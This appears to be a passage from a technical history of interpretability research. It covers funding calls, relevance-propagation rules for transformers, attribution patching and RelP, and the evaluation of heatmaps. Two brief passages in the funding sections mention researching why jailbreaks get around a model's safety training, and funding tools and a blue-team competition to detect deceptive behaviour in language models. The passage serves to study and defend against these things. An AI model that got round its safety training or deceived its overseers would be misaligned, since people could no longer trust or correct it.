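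Relevance scores might have helped with such a search, although researchers would have had to combine scores from many inputs to find neurons that matter in general. A reviewer could also have asked which relevance rule the applicants planned to use, since some rules have been proven to produce nearly the same pattern whatever the upper layers compute. Both are ordinary problems for a research proposal. Olah expected most applicants to propose something similar to the Circuits thread but said he was open to other ideas, and his text does not mention heatmaps or attribution. His terms allowed relevance propagation as a tool, though they ruled out heatmaps as a final product.

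### The grants of April 2022

Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) originally listed a total of $14,459,002 for the resulting grants. A later Good Ventures page with the same title and award date lists $16,604,737. Good Ventures is a foundation that makes grants on Open Philanthropy's recommendation.

| | Earlier version | Later version |
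|---|---|---|
| Total | $14,459,002 | $16,604,737 |
| Named recipients, all directions | 24 | 24 |
| Named recipients, interpretability | David Bau, Eugene Belilovsky, Ruth Fong, Roger Grosse, Monte MacDiarmid, Kevin Wang | David Bau, Eugene Belilovsky, Yonatan Belinkov, Ruth Fong, Surya Ganguli, Roger Grosse |

The later page includes a note that the amount changed in May 2025, so the extra $2,145,735 probably reflects a revised count of the same round, not a second round. The later page also omits four people whom Open Philanthropy had listed without an institution, including MacDiarmid and Wang, and adds four university researchers, including Belinkov and Ganguli. Neither page gives amounts for individual recipients, so nobody can match the new names to the additional money or calculate how much went to interpretability. If the 24 names on the later page are complete, the average grant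 was about $690,000.

Neither list includes anyone from the Berlin group. The pages name only successful applicants, so they don't show whether Open Philanthropy turned the group down or perhaps nobody in Berlin applied. The call was open for about ten weeks and circulated on a forum that few academics outside the safety community read. Only two of the 24 people on the later list, Belinkov at the Technion in Israel and David Krueger at Cambridge, worked outside North America.

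Some of the interpretability money nevertheless went to people from outside the mechanistic community. Fong, then at Princeton, was known for attribution research, including a method that looks for the smallest part of a picture whose removal changes a classifier's output. Belinkov came from natural language processing, and the year after the award he publicly criticised newcomers for ignoring earlier research. He and Bau had worked together on how a language model stores facts, one of the questions Olah had listed as important for safety.

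Fong's grant is the best evidence that a background in heatmaps did not disqualify an applicant. The evidence is limited because the record does not describe her project, and she may have won the money by proposing something closer to circuits. Open Philanthropy continued to fund academics in this area, later giving Bau's university, Northeastern, another $562,128 over two years for his research on interpreting large language models.

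### Stricter tests and narrower topics

By 2025 Open Philanthropy was offering more money on different terms. It planned to spend roughly $40 million over five months on technical AI safety research in 21 areas, and it asked applicants to begin with a 300-word expression of interest. Its *Request for Proposals* gives the same motive as before, the risk that AI systems might be misaligned, at a time when many researchers expected human-level AI within a decade.

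Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025) listed 21 research areas, none of which was about heatmaps over inputs, but it no longer made reverse engineering a general condition for interpretability projects. Partial understanding could also reduce risk, so one of the favoured areas was the practical use of white-box techniques, which draw on a model's weights or activations. Applicants in this area had to compare their technique with the best black-box alternatives, such as giving the model better instructions. The guide mentions a study in which steering a model with sparse autoencoder features reduced bias no better than careful prompting did.

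Relevance propagation would have fit these terms better than the 2021 terms. One suggested project was to explain why some jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety training, work better than others. Researchers might do this by finding which internal features contribute most to a refusal. This is an attribution problem, and a backward pass with relevance rules is one way to solve it. Applicants would still have had to show that the answer was more useful than anything they could learn without looking inside the model.

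Schmidt Sciences, another American philanthropic organisation, was more restrictive in 2026. It offered to fund interpretability research only on deceptive behaviour in language models, broadly meaning cases where a model's words or actions contradict what it internally represents as true or best. To count as successful, tools had to outperform methods that do not use the model's weights. Projects could receive between $300,000 and $1 million, and universities and nonprofits anywhere in the world could apply until 26 May.

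A new study of image classifiers in the style of the Clever Hans paper would have been out of scope for Schmidt Sciences. So would much mechanistic research, because the organisation excluded general-purpose auditing techniques and work on sparse autoencoders that did not test whether they help to monitor or steer a model. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Interpretability* also describes a planned competition in which blue teams would have to detect deceptive behaviour that they did not know about in advance. The competition would directly test whether interpretability can do what Olah wanted from it in 2021, and it would test a successor to SpRAy equally well.

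Schmidt Sciences offered up to $5 million per project through a parallel programme on trustworthy AI for applicants with broader projects. The programme covered understanding, predicting and controlling the risks of frontier AI systems, so a proposal on medical heatmaps would hardly have fitted there either.

Rezaei Jafari's support from MATS is the clearest case of safety money reaching the Berlin group. She and her colleagues completed the foundational experiments for RelP during the programme, and Neel Nanda is a co-author of the paper. German public money and safety money both supported the paper, which combined the two communities' methods. But MATS also introduces its participants to safety researchers, so the people she met there may have mattered more than the money.

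### Did the money come first?

The communities had different funders for most of this period, but it is less clear whether the funders wanted different things. Although Olah's requirements in 2021 were far from the Berlin group's usual research, nothing in the 2015 funding statement suggests that German ministries had asked for heatmaps or would have objected to research on circuits.

The idea that researchers chose their aims to suit the funders is the weakest part of the explanation. Bach and colleagues submitted their paper in May 2014, more than seven years before the call. Olah began explaining neurons from their weights in 2018, and the first Circuits essay appeared 19 months before the call. In the call, Olah cited the Circuits thread as proof that reverse engineering was possible on a small scale.

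The core research on circuits didn't depend on grants of this kind either. The researchers worked for OpenAI and later Anthropic. Some of these companies' investors and donors may have shared the researchers' worries about AI, but the 2021 call can't have given the researchers their aim, because they were already pursuing it.

Others in the safety community also wanted this kind of research before there was a call for it. About a week after Olah's text appeared, an alignment researcher responded in a forum post, *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP*. The researcher had become much more optimistic about mechanistic interpretability over the previous four years and credited Olah with championing it during that time. If anything, the researcher wanted even more focus on understanding tiny parts of a network in detail.

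The post presents an experiment from the Circuits thread as a model for the field. Switching off a set of curve-detecting neurons reduced a network's accuracy by 3.3 percent, and replacing them with a hand-written algorithm recovered about half the loss. The writer considered this result preliminary but thought that replacing parts of a network without making it worse was the right goal. A heatmap can't meet that standard because it doesn't provide an algorithm to replace the neurons. The standard came from a researcher's idea of what understanding requires, not from a funder.

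Money could have had more influence on people who joined later. Olah recommended searching for new features and circuits as a starter project because it carried little risk of failure. A student who followed this advice in 2022 could find worked examples, interested readers and a funder that had asked for such research, none of which the safety community offered to students who wanted to apply relevance propagation to hidden neurons. This difference probably prolonged the separation, though nobody has shown what these students would have studied without the grants. The effect was also limited, since only six of the 24 named recipients worked on interpretability, and Fong and Belinkov were among them.

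There is little reason to think that a different funder alone would have brought the communities together. Open Philanthropy had no rule against applicants from Berlin, and Olah's terms allowed proposals about hidden neurons. The German research ministry that had supported Müller and Samek in 2015 was also supporting BIFOLD when researchers there began studying circuits. Researchers had begun to separate into two communities before the safety grants started, and the grants mostly followed that division.

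## Attribution rules for transformers

Safety researchers mostly study language models, nearly all of which are transformers. The rules that the Berlin group had designed for image classifiers did not automatically work on transformers, which contain components that those classifiers lack. What safety researchers lost by ignoring relevance propagation therefore depends on which rules existed for transformers, when they appeared, and whether they worked better than the tools the mechanistic community already had.

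### Ranking the heads of a translation model

Researchers outside both communities used relevance propagation on a transformer's internal components a year before the first Circuits essay. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) studied models that translate English into Russian, German or French. The encoder, which reads the English sentence, had 48 attention heads. The researchers passed the score of the model's top-ranked word backward through the model and measured how much relevance each head received. In every layer, a few heads received far more than the others.

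They then looked at what the high-ranking heads attended to. Some nearly always attended to the word just before or after the current one. Others linked words by grammar, such as a verb and its object. In the first layer, the top-ranked head attended to rare words. In a model trained on film subtitles, it attended most to the rarest word of the sentence in 66 percent of cases, excluding sentences containing only very common words. A simpler measure of importance, how strongly a head concentrates on a single word, would have missed this head because its attention was usually spread out.

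To check the ranking, the researchers trained the encoder to switch off as many heads as possible. With 10 of the 48 heads left, the English-Russian model lost only 0.15 points of BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality that runs from 0 to 100. The heads with clear positional and grammatical roles were the last to be switched off. This supports the ranking only loosely, because the encoder's weights kept changing during the pruning and the remaining heads may have taken over functions from the others.

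Voita and colleagues showed that researchers could use relevance scores to choose which heads to examine first, and mechanistic researchers later used attribution patching for the same purpose. Voita and colleagues did not explain how heads work together, which Elhage and colleagues later did for induction heads.

### Why the gradient fails at a normalisation layer

Rules designed for transformers followed three years later. In *XAI for Transformers*, a collaboration between Tel Aviv University and the Berlin group, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) found that multiplying inputs by gradients breaks conservation in two places, the normalisation layers and the attention heads.

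A normalisation layer (LayerNorm) keeps a transformer's activations at a steady scale by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. A simplified version only divides by the length of the input vector. For the input x = (3, 4), the length |x| is 5. If the output is x1/|x|, it equals 0.6, and its gradients are:

∂/∂x1 = 1/|x| − x1²/|x|³ = 0.2 − 0.072 = 0.128

∂/∂x2 = −x1x2/|x|³ = −0.096

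Multiplying each gradient by its input gives 0.384 for x1 and −0.384 for x2. These scores add up to zero, although the output is 0.6. This happens for any input, because scaling both inputs by the same positive factor leaves the output unchanged. Ali and colleagues proved that a real normalisation layer has almost the same problem. It preserves only ε/(ε + variance) of the relevance, where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If ε is a thousandth of the variance, the layer preserves about 0.1 percent.

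Their remedy is to treat the denominator as a constant during the backward pass. The output is then simply x1/5, with gradients of 0.2 and 0, so x1 receives 0.6 and x2 receives nothing. Conservation holds again, but the new scores are not better in every respect:

| | x1 | x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.384 | −0.384 | 0 |
| Denominator held constant | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Fall in the output when this input alone is set to zero | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.2 |

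Holding the denominator constant gives the exact effect of removing x1, which the gradient understates. It misses the effect of x2, which lowers the output by making the vector longer and which the gradient captures approximately. Missing this effect often matters less in a real transformer, where the denominator depends on hundreds of numbers and most components change it only slightly.

### When an input also attracts attention

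An attention head computes a weighted sum of its input words, y = Σ p_i x_i, where the weights p_i add up to 1 and depend on the words. A word can therefore affect the output through both its value x_i and the weight it receives, and the gradient includes both effects.

Suppose an attention head reads two inputs, 2 and 0, and also uses them as attention scores. A softmax turns these scores into weights and gives the first input a weight of 0.88, so the output is 1.76. The gradient for the first input is 0.88 from its content plus 0.21 because increasing the input also increases its weight. Multiplying this gradient by the input gives an attribution of about 2.18, which is more than the whole output. Ali and colleagues avoid this by holding the attention weights constant, which brings the attribution back to 1.76.

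Both rules take very little programming. A researcher marks the attention weights and denominators as constants, using a command built into the usual software, and then multiplies inputs by gradients as before. On one set of film reviews, this took 0.012 seconds per explanation, compared with 0.017 for the unmodified gradient and 0.024 for the prediction.

Ali and colleagues tested the rules on nine datasets of text, images and molecules. For text, they started with an empty sentence, added the words back in order of relevance, and scored each explanation by how quickly the model's confidence in the correct answer rose. A higher score means that the explanation ranked the important words (or parts of a molecule) first.

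| Method | Film reviews (SST-2) | Film reviews (IMDB) | Hate speech | Molecules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.847 | 0.920 | 0.772 | 0.646 |
| Attention held constant | 0.855 | 0.911 | 0.797 | 0.645 |
| Denominators held constant | 0.907 | 0.935 | 0.829 | 0.702 |
| Both | 0.908 | 0.939 | 0.838 | 0.707 |

Most of the improvement came from the normalisation rule. The attention rule alone was slightly worse than the plain gradient on two of these four datasets.

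The paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning, where mechanistic researchers could easily have found it. But it again presented relevance propagation as a way to score inputs. In its example of a practical use, the names "lee" and "barry" pushed a film-review classifier toward a positive prediction, while "chan" and "castro" pushed it toward a negative one. A reader interested in circuits would have had to notice for themselves that the same backward pass also scores every head and neuron along the way.

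### Attribution patching and its repairs

The mechanistic community's own backward method came out of a project that Neel Nanda began at Anthropic. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, gives much of the credit to Olah, Elhage and two others on the team at the time. For a component n and a quantity L, such as the model's confidence in the right answer, the estimate is:

estimated effect = (n(other prompt) − n(original prompt)) · ∂L/∂n

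The estimate assumes that L keeps changing at the rate given by the gradient at the original prompt. The estimate is accurate for small changes in activations and for components whose effects are nearly linear, but it can be inaccurate when the two prompts produce very different activations.

Nanda noticed in 2022 that normalisation also makes patching effects harder to predict, and recommended treating its denominator as fixed. Ali and colleagues had proposed the same step that February because they wanted the relevance scores to add up to the output.

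In the simplified layer, fixing the denominator helps when patching changes the vector's direction but not its length. For example, replacing (3, 4) with (−4, 3) lowers the output from 0.6 to −0.8, a change of −1.4. The fixed denominator gives exactly this change, while the ordinary gradient predicts a change of only −0.8. If patching only makes the vector 10 percent longer, the output does not change. The gradient correctly predicts this, but the fixed denominator predicts an increase of 0.06.

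Kramár and colleagues worked this out more generally in their 2024 paper on AtP*, an improved version of attribution patching. Fixing the denominator usually helps when the original and replacement vectors are more than 60 degrees apart, and often hurts when they are close. They expected it to help with patching the residual stream, the running total to which all layers add their results, but not with patching the single heads and neurons they studied. They left an experimental test to others.

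AtP* instead fixes errors in attribution patching caused by saturated attention and by effects that cancel out. Kramár and colleagues tested it on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. They used its estimates only to decide which components to patch first, so direct patching would reveal any component that had scored too high. An important component that scored too low was a bigger problem, because they might never patch it. Attribution patching found the important components with less computation than any other method they tested, and the AtP* fixes improved it further.

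The advice on when to use attribution patching depended on the size of the component. Attribution patching suits neurons and heads because they are numerous and their effects are fairly linear. Whole layers are fewer and their effects are less linear, so researchers may do better to patch them directly. This matters for judging what relevance rules could have added.

### Relevance rules inside attribution patching

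Rezaei Jafari and colleagues combined the two lines of research in RelP, short for relevance patching. They kept the formula for attribution patching but replaced the gradient:

RelP score = (n(other prompt) − n(original prompt)) · ρ(n)

Here ρ is the propagation coefficient, the number that multiplies a component's activation to give its relevance. In the two-input network from the background section, the basic rule's coefficients equal the gradients, so RelP and attribution patching would give identical results. The two methods differ only where a relevance rule produces coefficients that differ from the gradients.

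Rezaei Jafari and colleagues departed from it in three places:

- **Normalisation:** they held the denominators constant, as Ali and colleagues had done.
- **Activation functions:** many transformers use GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU that multiplies its input x by a number Φ(x) between 0 and 1. The rule holds Φ(x) constant.
- **Multiplicative gates:** the Qwen2 and Gemma 2 models multiply pairs of activations. Gradient times input would credit each factor with the whole product, so the rule gives each of them half.

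They used the basic relevance rule for ordinary weights, which agrees with the gradient. They did not use a special rule for attention.

The activation rule corrects a serious weakness of the gradient. At x = −0.75, GELU outputs −0.17 and has a slope of only 0.0008, so the gradient predicts that changing x will have almost no effect. But if x rises to 0, the output rises by 0.17. The rule predicts this rise exactly because it uses Φ(−0.75), which is 0.227, as the slope. For other changes, the rule is only an approximation. If x rises to 2, the output rises by about 2.12, while the rule predicts 0.62 and the gradient 0.002.

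### Eight models and a hundred pairs of prompts

The main experiment used indirect object identification, a standard test task in circuit research. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", for example, the model should continue with "Mary". Rezaei Jafari and colleagues made 100 such prompts and paired each with a version in which the two names were swapped. They set out to explain the difference between the model's scores for the two names.

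In each of eight models, they patched the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs, and compared the measured effects with both estimates. A correlation of 1 means the estimates rise and fall in exact proportion to the measured effects, and 0 means no linear relationship. The table rounds correlations to two decimal places.

| Model | Residual stream: gradient → RelP | Attention outputs: gradient → RelP | MLP outputs: gradient → RelP |
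|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.67 → 0.88 | 0.96 → 0.98 | 0.55 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.73 → 0.90 | 0.98 → 0.99 | 0.51 → 0.97 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 → 0.87 | 0.88 → 0.90 | 0.50 → 0.95 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.68 → 0.92 | 0.93 → 0.97 | 0.72 → 0.98 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |
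| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.95 |

RelP did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The exception was attention outputs in GPT-2 Small, where both methods were already very accurate. The gain in GPT-2 Large, from 0.006 to 0.956, was by far the largest and is not typical. The median gain was about 0.44 for MLP outputs, 0.21 for the residual stream and only 0.02 for attention outputs. Neither method did well on Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, so RelP may not work well on the much bigger models that safety researchers care about most.

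A few bad estimates can bring a correlation close to zero, so attribution patching may still have been accurate for some layers. In GPT-2 Small, its errors were especially visible in the first MLP layer, which works as an extension of the model's word representations. Nanda had already warned that linear estimates were unreliable there.

RelP has an advantage on whole layers, but researchers need estimates least there because direct patching takes relatively few runs. GPT-2 Large has 36 layers, so patching every MLP output for a 15-token prompt takes 540 runs, while patching every MLP neuron would take about 2.8 million. The researchers also had to do the direct patching anyway to check the estimates' accuracy. RelP's advantage on whole layers would reduce computation much more on long prompts and large models, which the experiment did not cover.

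The comparison included only one other estimate, plain attribution patching. It omitted AtP* and the version with fixed denominators that Nanda had recommended for the residual stream in 2022. The mechanistic community could perhaps have achieved part of the gain with its own tools.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues applied their rules together, so their results don't show how much each one helped. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* helps to narrow this down by comparing attribution patching on ordinary GPT-2 Small with attribution patching on a version that works without normalisation layers. It used the same kind of task, and the researchers were surprised that removing the layers brought no improvement. So normalisation is probably not the whole reason for the gradient's failures, and the activation rule may have contributed much of RelP's improvement. This evidence is indirect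 because the two versions have different weights.

### Circuits made of learned features

Another experiment was closer to what mechanistic researchers were doing by then. Sparse autoencoders produce so many features that patching them one at a time often takes too much compute. Marks and colleagues had found circuits of these features with integrated gradients, which is more accurate than a single gradient but needs a forward and a backward pass for each of several steps.

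Rezaei Jafari and colleagues repeated this on Pythia-70M with sentences that test whether a verb agrees with its subject. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". They used 300 examples to find the circuits and 100 others to test them, with this measure of faithfulness:

faithfulness = (circuit alone − nothing) / (whole model − nothing)

Each term is the model's preference for the correct verb. "Nothing" is the model with every component replaced by its average activation. A circuit that does as well as the whole model scores 1.

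RelP's circuits were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients. They were somewhat better when made of neurons instead of features, and when they left out the parts of the attention and MLP activations that the autoencoders fail to capture. Integrated gradients took ten steps, while RelP needed two forward passes and one backward pass. With either method, about 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, but accounting for half of it with neurons took about 1,500.

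Researchers had already found circuits of similar quality with integrated gradients, so the benefit here was speed. Speed can still determine which experiments they attempt, especially on a model a thousand times larger than this one.

### Frozen attention in Anthropic's circuit tracing

In March 2025 Anthropic's interpretability team published circuit tracing, a method for graphing how features in a language model influence one another on a particular prompt. It replaces the MLP layers with learned sparse features and freezes the attention patterns and normalisation denominators at their values for that prompt. Ali and colleagues had held both constant three years earlier.

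Freezing serves the same purpose in both methods. Once these quantities are fixed, each feature's input is a weighted sum of the features before it, so a researcher can calculate an earlier feature's direct contribution by multiplying its activation by a weight. The contributions add up to the total input, apart from constant terms. This sum is very similar to conservation, and the same products appear in the numerator of the basic relevance rule.

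The method also has the same limitation. Because it treats the attention pattern as a constant, nothing in the graph can explain why a head attended to one word and not another. In the circuit that earlier researchers had found for the task with Mary and John, some heads work by steering the attention of later heads away from the repeated name. A method that holds attention constant does not credit those heads for this effect.

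Anthropic probably did not need to borrow the idea from Berlin, because its researchers had already used both parts of it. Elhage and colleagues froze attention patterns in December 2021, two months before Ali and colleagues released their paper, to treat small transformers as sums of linear paths. Nanda's advice on denominators came from a project he had begun in the same team. By 2023, freezing the normalisation was common in mechanistic research.

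Citations in the research between these projects fit this account. Kramár and colleagues credit the fixed denominator to Nanda and cite neither the founding paper of relevance propagation nor the one by Ali and colleagues. This makes a separate discovery likely but doesn't prove it. Someone on the team may have read the Berlin paper, though the step is simple enough that several people could have thought of it.

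Safety researchers discovered the technique independently, which reduces the estimated loss from the two fields developing apart. They still lacked the theory behind the rules, including the proof that gradients lose nearly all relevance at a normalisation layer.

### Sending relevance through the attention weights

The Berlin group did not stop at frozen attention. In 2024 Achtibat and colleagues introduced AttnLRP, which also assigns relevance to the attention weights, so that an explanation can include the reasons a head looked where it did. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, describe its two new rules. Where a head multiplies attention weights by the content of the words, half of the relevance goes to the weights and half to the content. The relevance of the weights then passes back through the softmax to the attention scores:

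R(z_i) = z_i ( R(p_i) − p_i Σ_k R(p_k) )

Here z_i is the score for word i and p_i is the resulting weight. The formula is what gradient times input gives for a softmax, so, as with the gradient, little relevance reaches the scores when attention is saturated. With scores of 2 and 0 and a relevance of 1 on the first weight, about 0.24 reaches the first score. With scores of 10 and 0, only about 0.0005 does. So AttnLRP would not have replaced the repair in AtP*, which recomputes the attention weights exactly.

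You and colleagues found another problem, which they illustrate by multiplying 2, 3 and 4 to get 24. Splitting relevance equally at each multiplication gives different results depending on the order in which the network multiplies:

| Order | Score for 2 | Score for 3 | Score for 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2 × 3) × 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 2 × (3 × 4) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Fall in the output when this number alone becomes zero | 24 | 24 | 24 |

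The two networks compute the same function, so a researcher would normally want the same explanation for both. You et al. confirmed the problem on two small networks for recognising handwritten digits, which shared all their weights and differed only in the order of multiplication. The two networks' AttnLRP scores had a correlation of 0.79. Neither set of scores correlated much with the effect of removing individual pixels (0.07 and −0.07).

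This objection may matter less to mechanistic researchers than to someone who explains decisions to customers. The researchers want to know how a network computes its answer, and two networks that take different steps may deserve different descriptions. But the order in which a program multiplies three numbers is hardly a meaningful difference to them.

### Comparing relevance with removing a word

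The same study compared relevance scores on BERT, an earlier transformer that reads a whole text at once, with leave-one-out tests, which remove a single word and record how much the output changes. For short film reviews, the correlation was only 0.22 for AttnLRP, compared with 0.52 for the older approach of Ali and colleagues, which holds attention constant. For longer reviews, the two did about equally badly, at 0.25 and 0.26. Integrated gradients did worse on both, with correlations of −0.05 and 0.00.

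These results are a reason not to treat relevance scores as predictions of what happens when a word is removed. They are weaker evidence that the scores are wrong, because removing one word at a time can miss the importance of words with similar meanings. If a review calls a film both "wonderful" and "superb", removing either word may change little, although together they determine the verdict.

You et al. also removed words cumulatively, from most to least relevant and in the reverse order, and measured the gap between the two curves. On the short reviews, AttnLRP scored 0.83, constant attention 0.79 and leave-one-out 0.78. On the long reviews, AttnLRP scored 6.36, constant attention 6.75 and leave-one-out 3.14. So the relevance methods were better than leave-one-out at ordering words for removal, even though they predicted the effects of single removals poorly.

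The finding has limited bearing on RelP, which scores internal components instead of words and doesn't use AttnLRP's rules. RelP's comparison with activation patching is more direct evidence. But a safety researcher who adopted the Berlin group's newest rules in 2024, assuming they were the best available, might have gotten worse estimates of single-word effects than with the 2022 rules.

### When better rules became available

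The largest gains in the RelP experiments required rules that safety researchers could not simply have copied in 2022. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early versions of relevance propagation for transformers, including the one by Ali and colleagues, had no rule for the activation functions in MLP layers. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues credit the rule they used to a 2024 paper that some of them co-wrote about a different kind of language model. The RelP paper came out only a year later.

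A mechanistic researcher who knew the method well could have worked out the missing rule earlier, since it only requires holding one more factor constant. Closer contact between the two fields might well have led to this. If so, the separation delayed better estimates for whole layers by a few years, mostly while researchers were studying models small enough to patch directly.

Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting LRP* that all earlier LRP rules for transformers, including AttnLRP, ignored the signals that encode each word's position in a sentence. This omission can break conservation, and correcting it improved explanations of text and images.

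Software was another obstacle. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) notes that the package for AttnLRP supported only a few model families and needed a specially modified copy of the code for each. Gradients work on any network without such preparation. According to the paper, this difference is why much recent research on explanations leaves out relevance propagation. The paper offers a version that defines rules for 47 basic operations instead of for whole layers. Software was less of an obstacle for the rules of Ali and colleagues, which anyone could add to a model in a few lines of code.

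A comparison in *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how relevance-style rules perform on a larger model. The paper's method, developed at Kyungpook National University in South Korea, passes a target word's score backward through a mostly frozen transformer. It borrows its treatment of the softmax from AttnLRP and doesn't need a second prompt. The researchers ranked the heads and neurons of Llama-3.1-8B, then switched off the highest-ranked ones or kept only those, and combined the results into a single score.

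| Ranking method | Recalling facts | Indirect objects |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 123.5 | 86.9 |
| Attribution patching | 81.4 | 84.4 |
| Size of each head's activation | 92.8 | 92.9 |

The new method scored far higher than attribution patching on facts but only slightly higher on indirect objects. Scores can exceed 100 because a model can do better without components that work against the correct answer. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because attribution patching is designed to estimate the effect of swapping activations between prompts, not of switching components off. The comparison did not include RelP.

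The last row is awkward for both communities because ranking heads by the size of their activations, which requires no backward pass, beat attribution patching on both tasks and the relevance-style method on one. Jantsch and colleagues argue that their method finds the most important components sooner, and that the combined score does not show this.

They also compared their scores with direct patching of all 1,024 attention heads on the indirect-object task. The correlation was 0.80, and the two rankings shared 14 of their top 20 heads. Patching only the 20 highest-scoring heads would have avoided about 98 percent of the runs but missed six of the top 20 heads found by direct patching.

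## Old lessons about testing explanations

By 2025, some people in AI safety were grouping heatmaps with newer mechanistic tools as failures. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) reviews techniques that caused excitement and then disappointed. These include saliency maps, some of which had failed the 2018 randomisation tests, and sparse autoencoders, which did worse than a simple baseline when Google DeepMind used them to detect harmful intent in users' messages. Casper had already accused the safety community of renaming known problems. That criticism is more serious if the community also repeated known mistakes, because a test that exposes misleading explanations is useful to anyone who explains networks, whatever their goal.

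### Deleting the most relevant pixels first

Nobody knows in advance which pixels a network used, so researchers can't simply mark a heatmap right or wrong. The Berlin group's answer was pixel-flipping, the test that removes the most relevant pixels first. *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015) traces the idea to the founding paper of relevance propagation, which tried it on handwritten digits. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended it to colour photographs by replacing squares of 9 by 9 pixels with random values. They summarised the result as the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), averaged over all pictures:

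AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × Σ_k ( f(x_0) − f(x_k) )

Here f(x_0) is the output for the intact picture, f(x_k) is the output after k removals, and the sum runs from k = 0 to the last removal, L. The score is higher when the output falls earlier.

The two-input network from the background section outputs 5 for inputs of 2 and 1. The table shows the effect of replacing each input in turn, first with 0 and then with 1.

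| Input removed first | Outputs with 0 as replacement | AOPC | Outputs with 1 as replacement | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 5 → 1 → 0 | 3 | 5 → 2 → 2 | 2 |
| x2 | 5 → 6 → 0 | 1.33 | 5 → 5 → 2 | 1 |

Removing x1 first gives the better score in both cases. The basic rule, the γ rule and the z⁺ rule all rank x1 first, so they get the same AOPC, even though they differ on whether x2 counts for or against the output. Pixel-flipping tests only the order of the scores. The result also depends on the replacement value, which is independent of the heatmap.

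Samek and colleagues used 5,040 photographs from each of three collections and replaced 100 squares in each picture, or about 16 percent of its area. Relevance propagation scored highest on all three, in a test designed by its own inventors. On one collection, sensitivity maps, which use the gradient, did worse than replacing squares at random. The inventors pointed out that the test does not reward conservation, and many other groups ran it on their own methods.

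### Pictures unlike anything in training

A photograph with 100 squares of coloured noise is unlike any image in the network's training data. The network's output may fall because the noise hides something important, or just because the picture is unusual. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) credits this objection to two 2017 papers, one co-written by Ruth Fong. Samek and colleagues had nearly raised it in 2015, when they attributed the worst result for sensitivity maps to differences between the pictures and the network's training data.

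Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a remedy called Remove and Retrain (ROAR). All four researchers, including Kindermans, were at Google Brain. The test has four steps:

1. Make a heatmap for every picture in the training and test sets.
2. Replace the highest-scoring pixels, for example the top 10 or 90 percent, with the average colour.
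3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered pictures.
4. Compare its accuracy with that of a network trained on pictures with randomly chosen pixels removed.

If the heatmaps found the informative pixels, a new network trained on images with those pixels removed should do worse than one trained on images with random pixels removed. Because the network has seen altered images throughout its training, unfamiliarity with such images can't explain its mistakes.

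Removing 90 percent of the pixels at random from ImageNet pictures cut the original network's accuracy from 76.68 percent to 0.5 percent, but a network retrained on the altered pictures reached 63.53 percent. Missing information can therefore explain only a small part of the original drop.

An artificial example with 16 inputs, only four of them informative, showed the same problem. The researchers removed the inputs in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 useless ones. Without retraining, accuracy still fell quickly, which made a completely wrong ranking look good. When they retrained the model, accuracy stayed level until the useless inputs were gone.

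On three collections of photographs, the gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than choosing pixels at random. Two methods that combine heatmaps for 15 noisy copies of a picture did much better. Hooker and colleagues did not test relevance propagation and warned against applying their results to untested methods.

Retraining introduced its own problems. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* notes that the new network can use the positions of the missing pixels as clues. If a heatmap covers a bird exactly, removing those pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole that a network could learn to recognise. *GANMEX* (2020) adds that the test is more informative about which features matter in the dataset than about the network being explained.

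The horse classifier illustrates this second problem. A correct heatmap for it marks the copyright tag. If researchers removed all the tags and trained a new classifier, it could learn to recognise the horses themselves and might be almost as accurate as the original. The test would then give the correct heatmap a bad score. This is a major drawback for safety researchers, who usually want to know what one particular model is doing.

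Retraining also takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues created 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each. Nobody could train a large language model from scratch for every proposed circuit, so mechanistic researchers could hardly have copied this method, though they could have learned from the objection behind it.

### The Quantus toolkit

By 2023 there were so many tests for heatmaps that the Berlin group helped to build a software toolkit for them, called Quantus. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) credits it to Anna Hedström and seven co-authors, among them Samek and Lapuschkin. According to *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025), a review of explanation methods, Quantus sorts tests into six groups. They cover, roughly, the following questions:

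- **Faithfulness:** does the output change when the highest-scoring inputs change? Pixel-flipping belongs here.
- **Robustness:** do nearly identical inputs get similar explanations?
- **Localisation:** does the relevance fall on the right object?
- **Complexity:** does the explanation concentrate on a few inputs?
- **Randomisation:** does the explanation change when the weights are random?
- **Axiomatic tests:** does the explanation have properties such as conservation?

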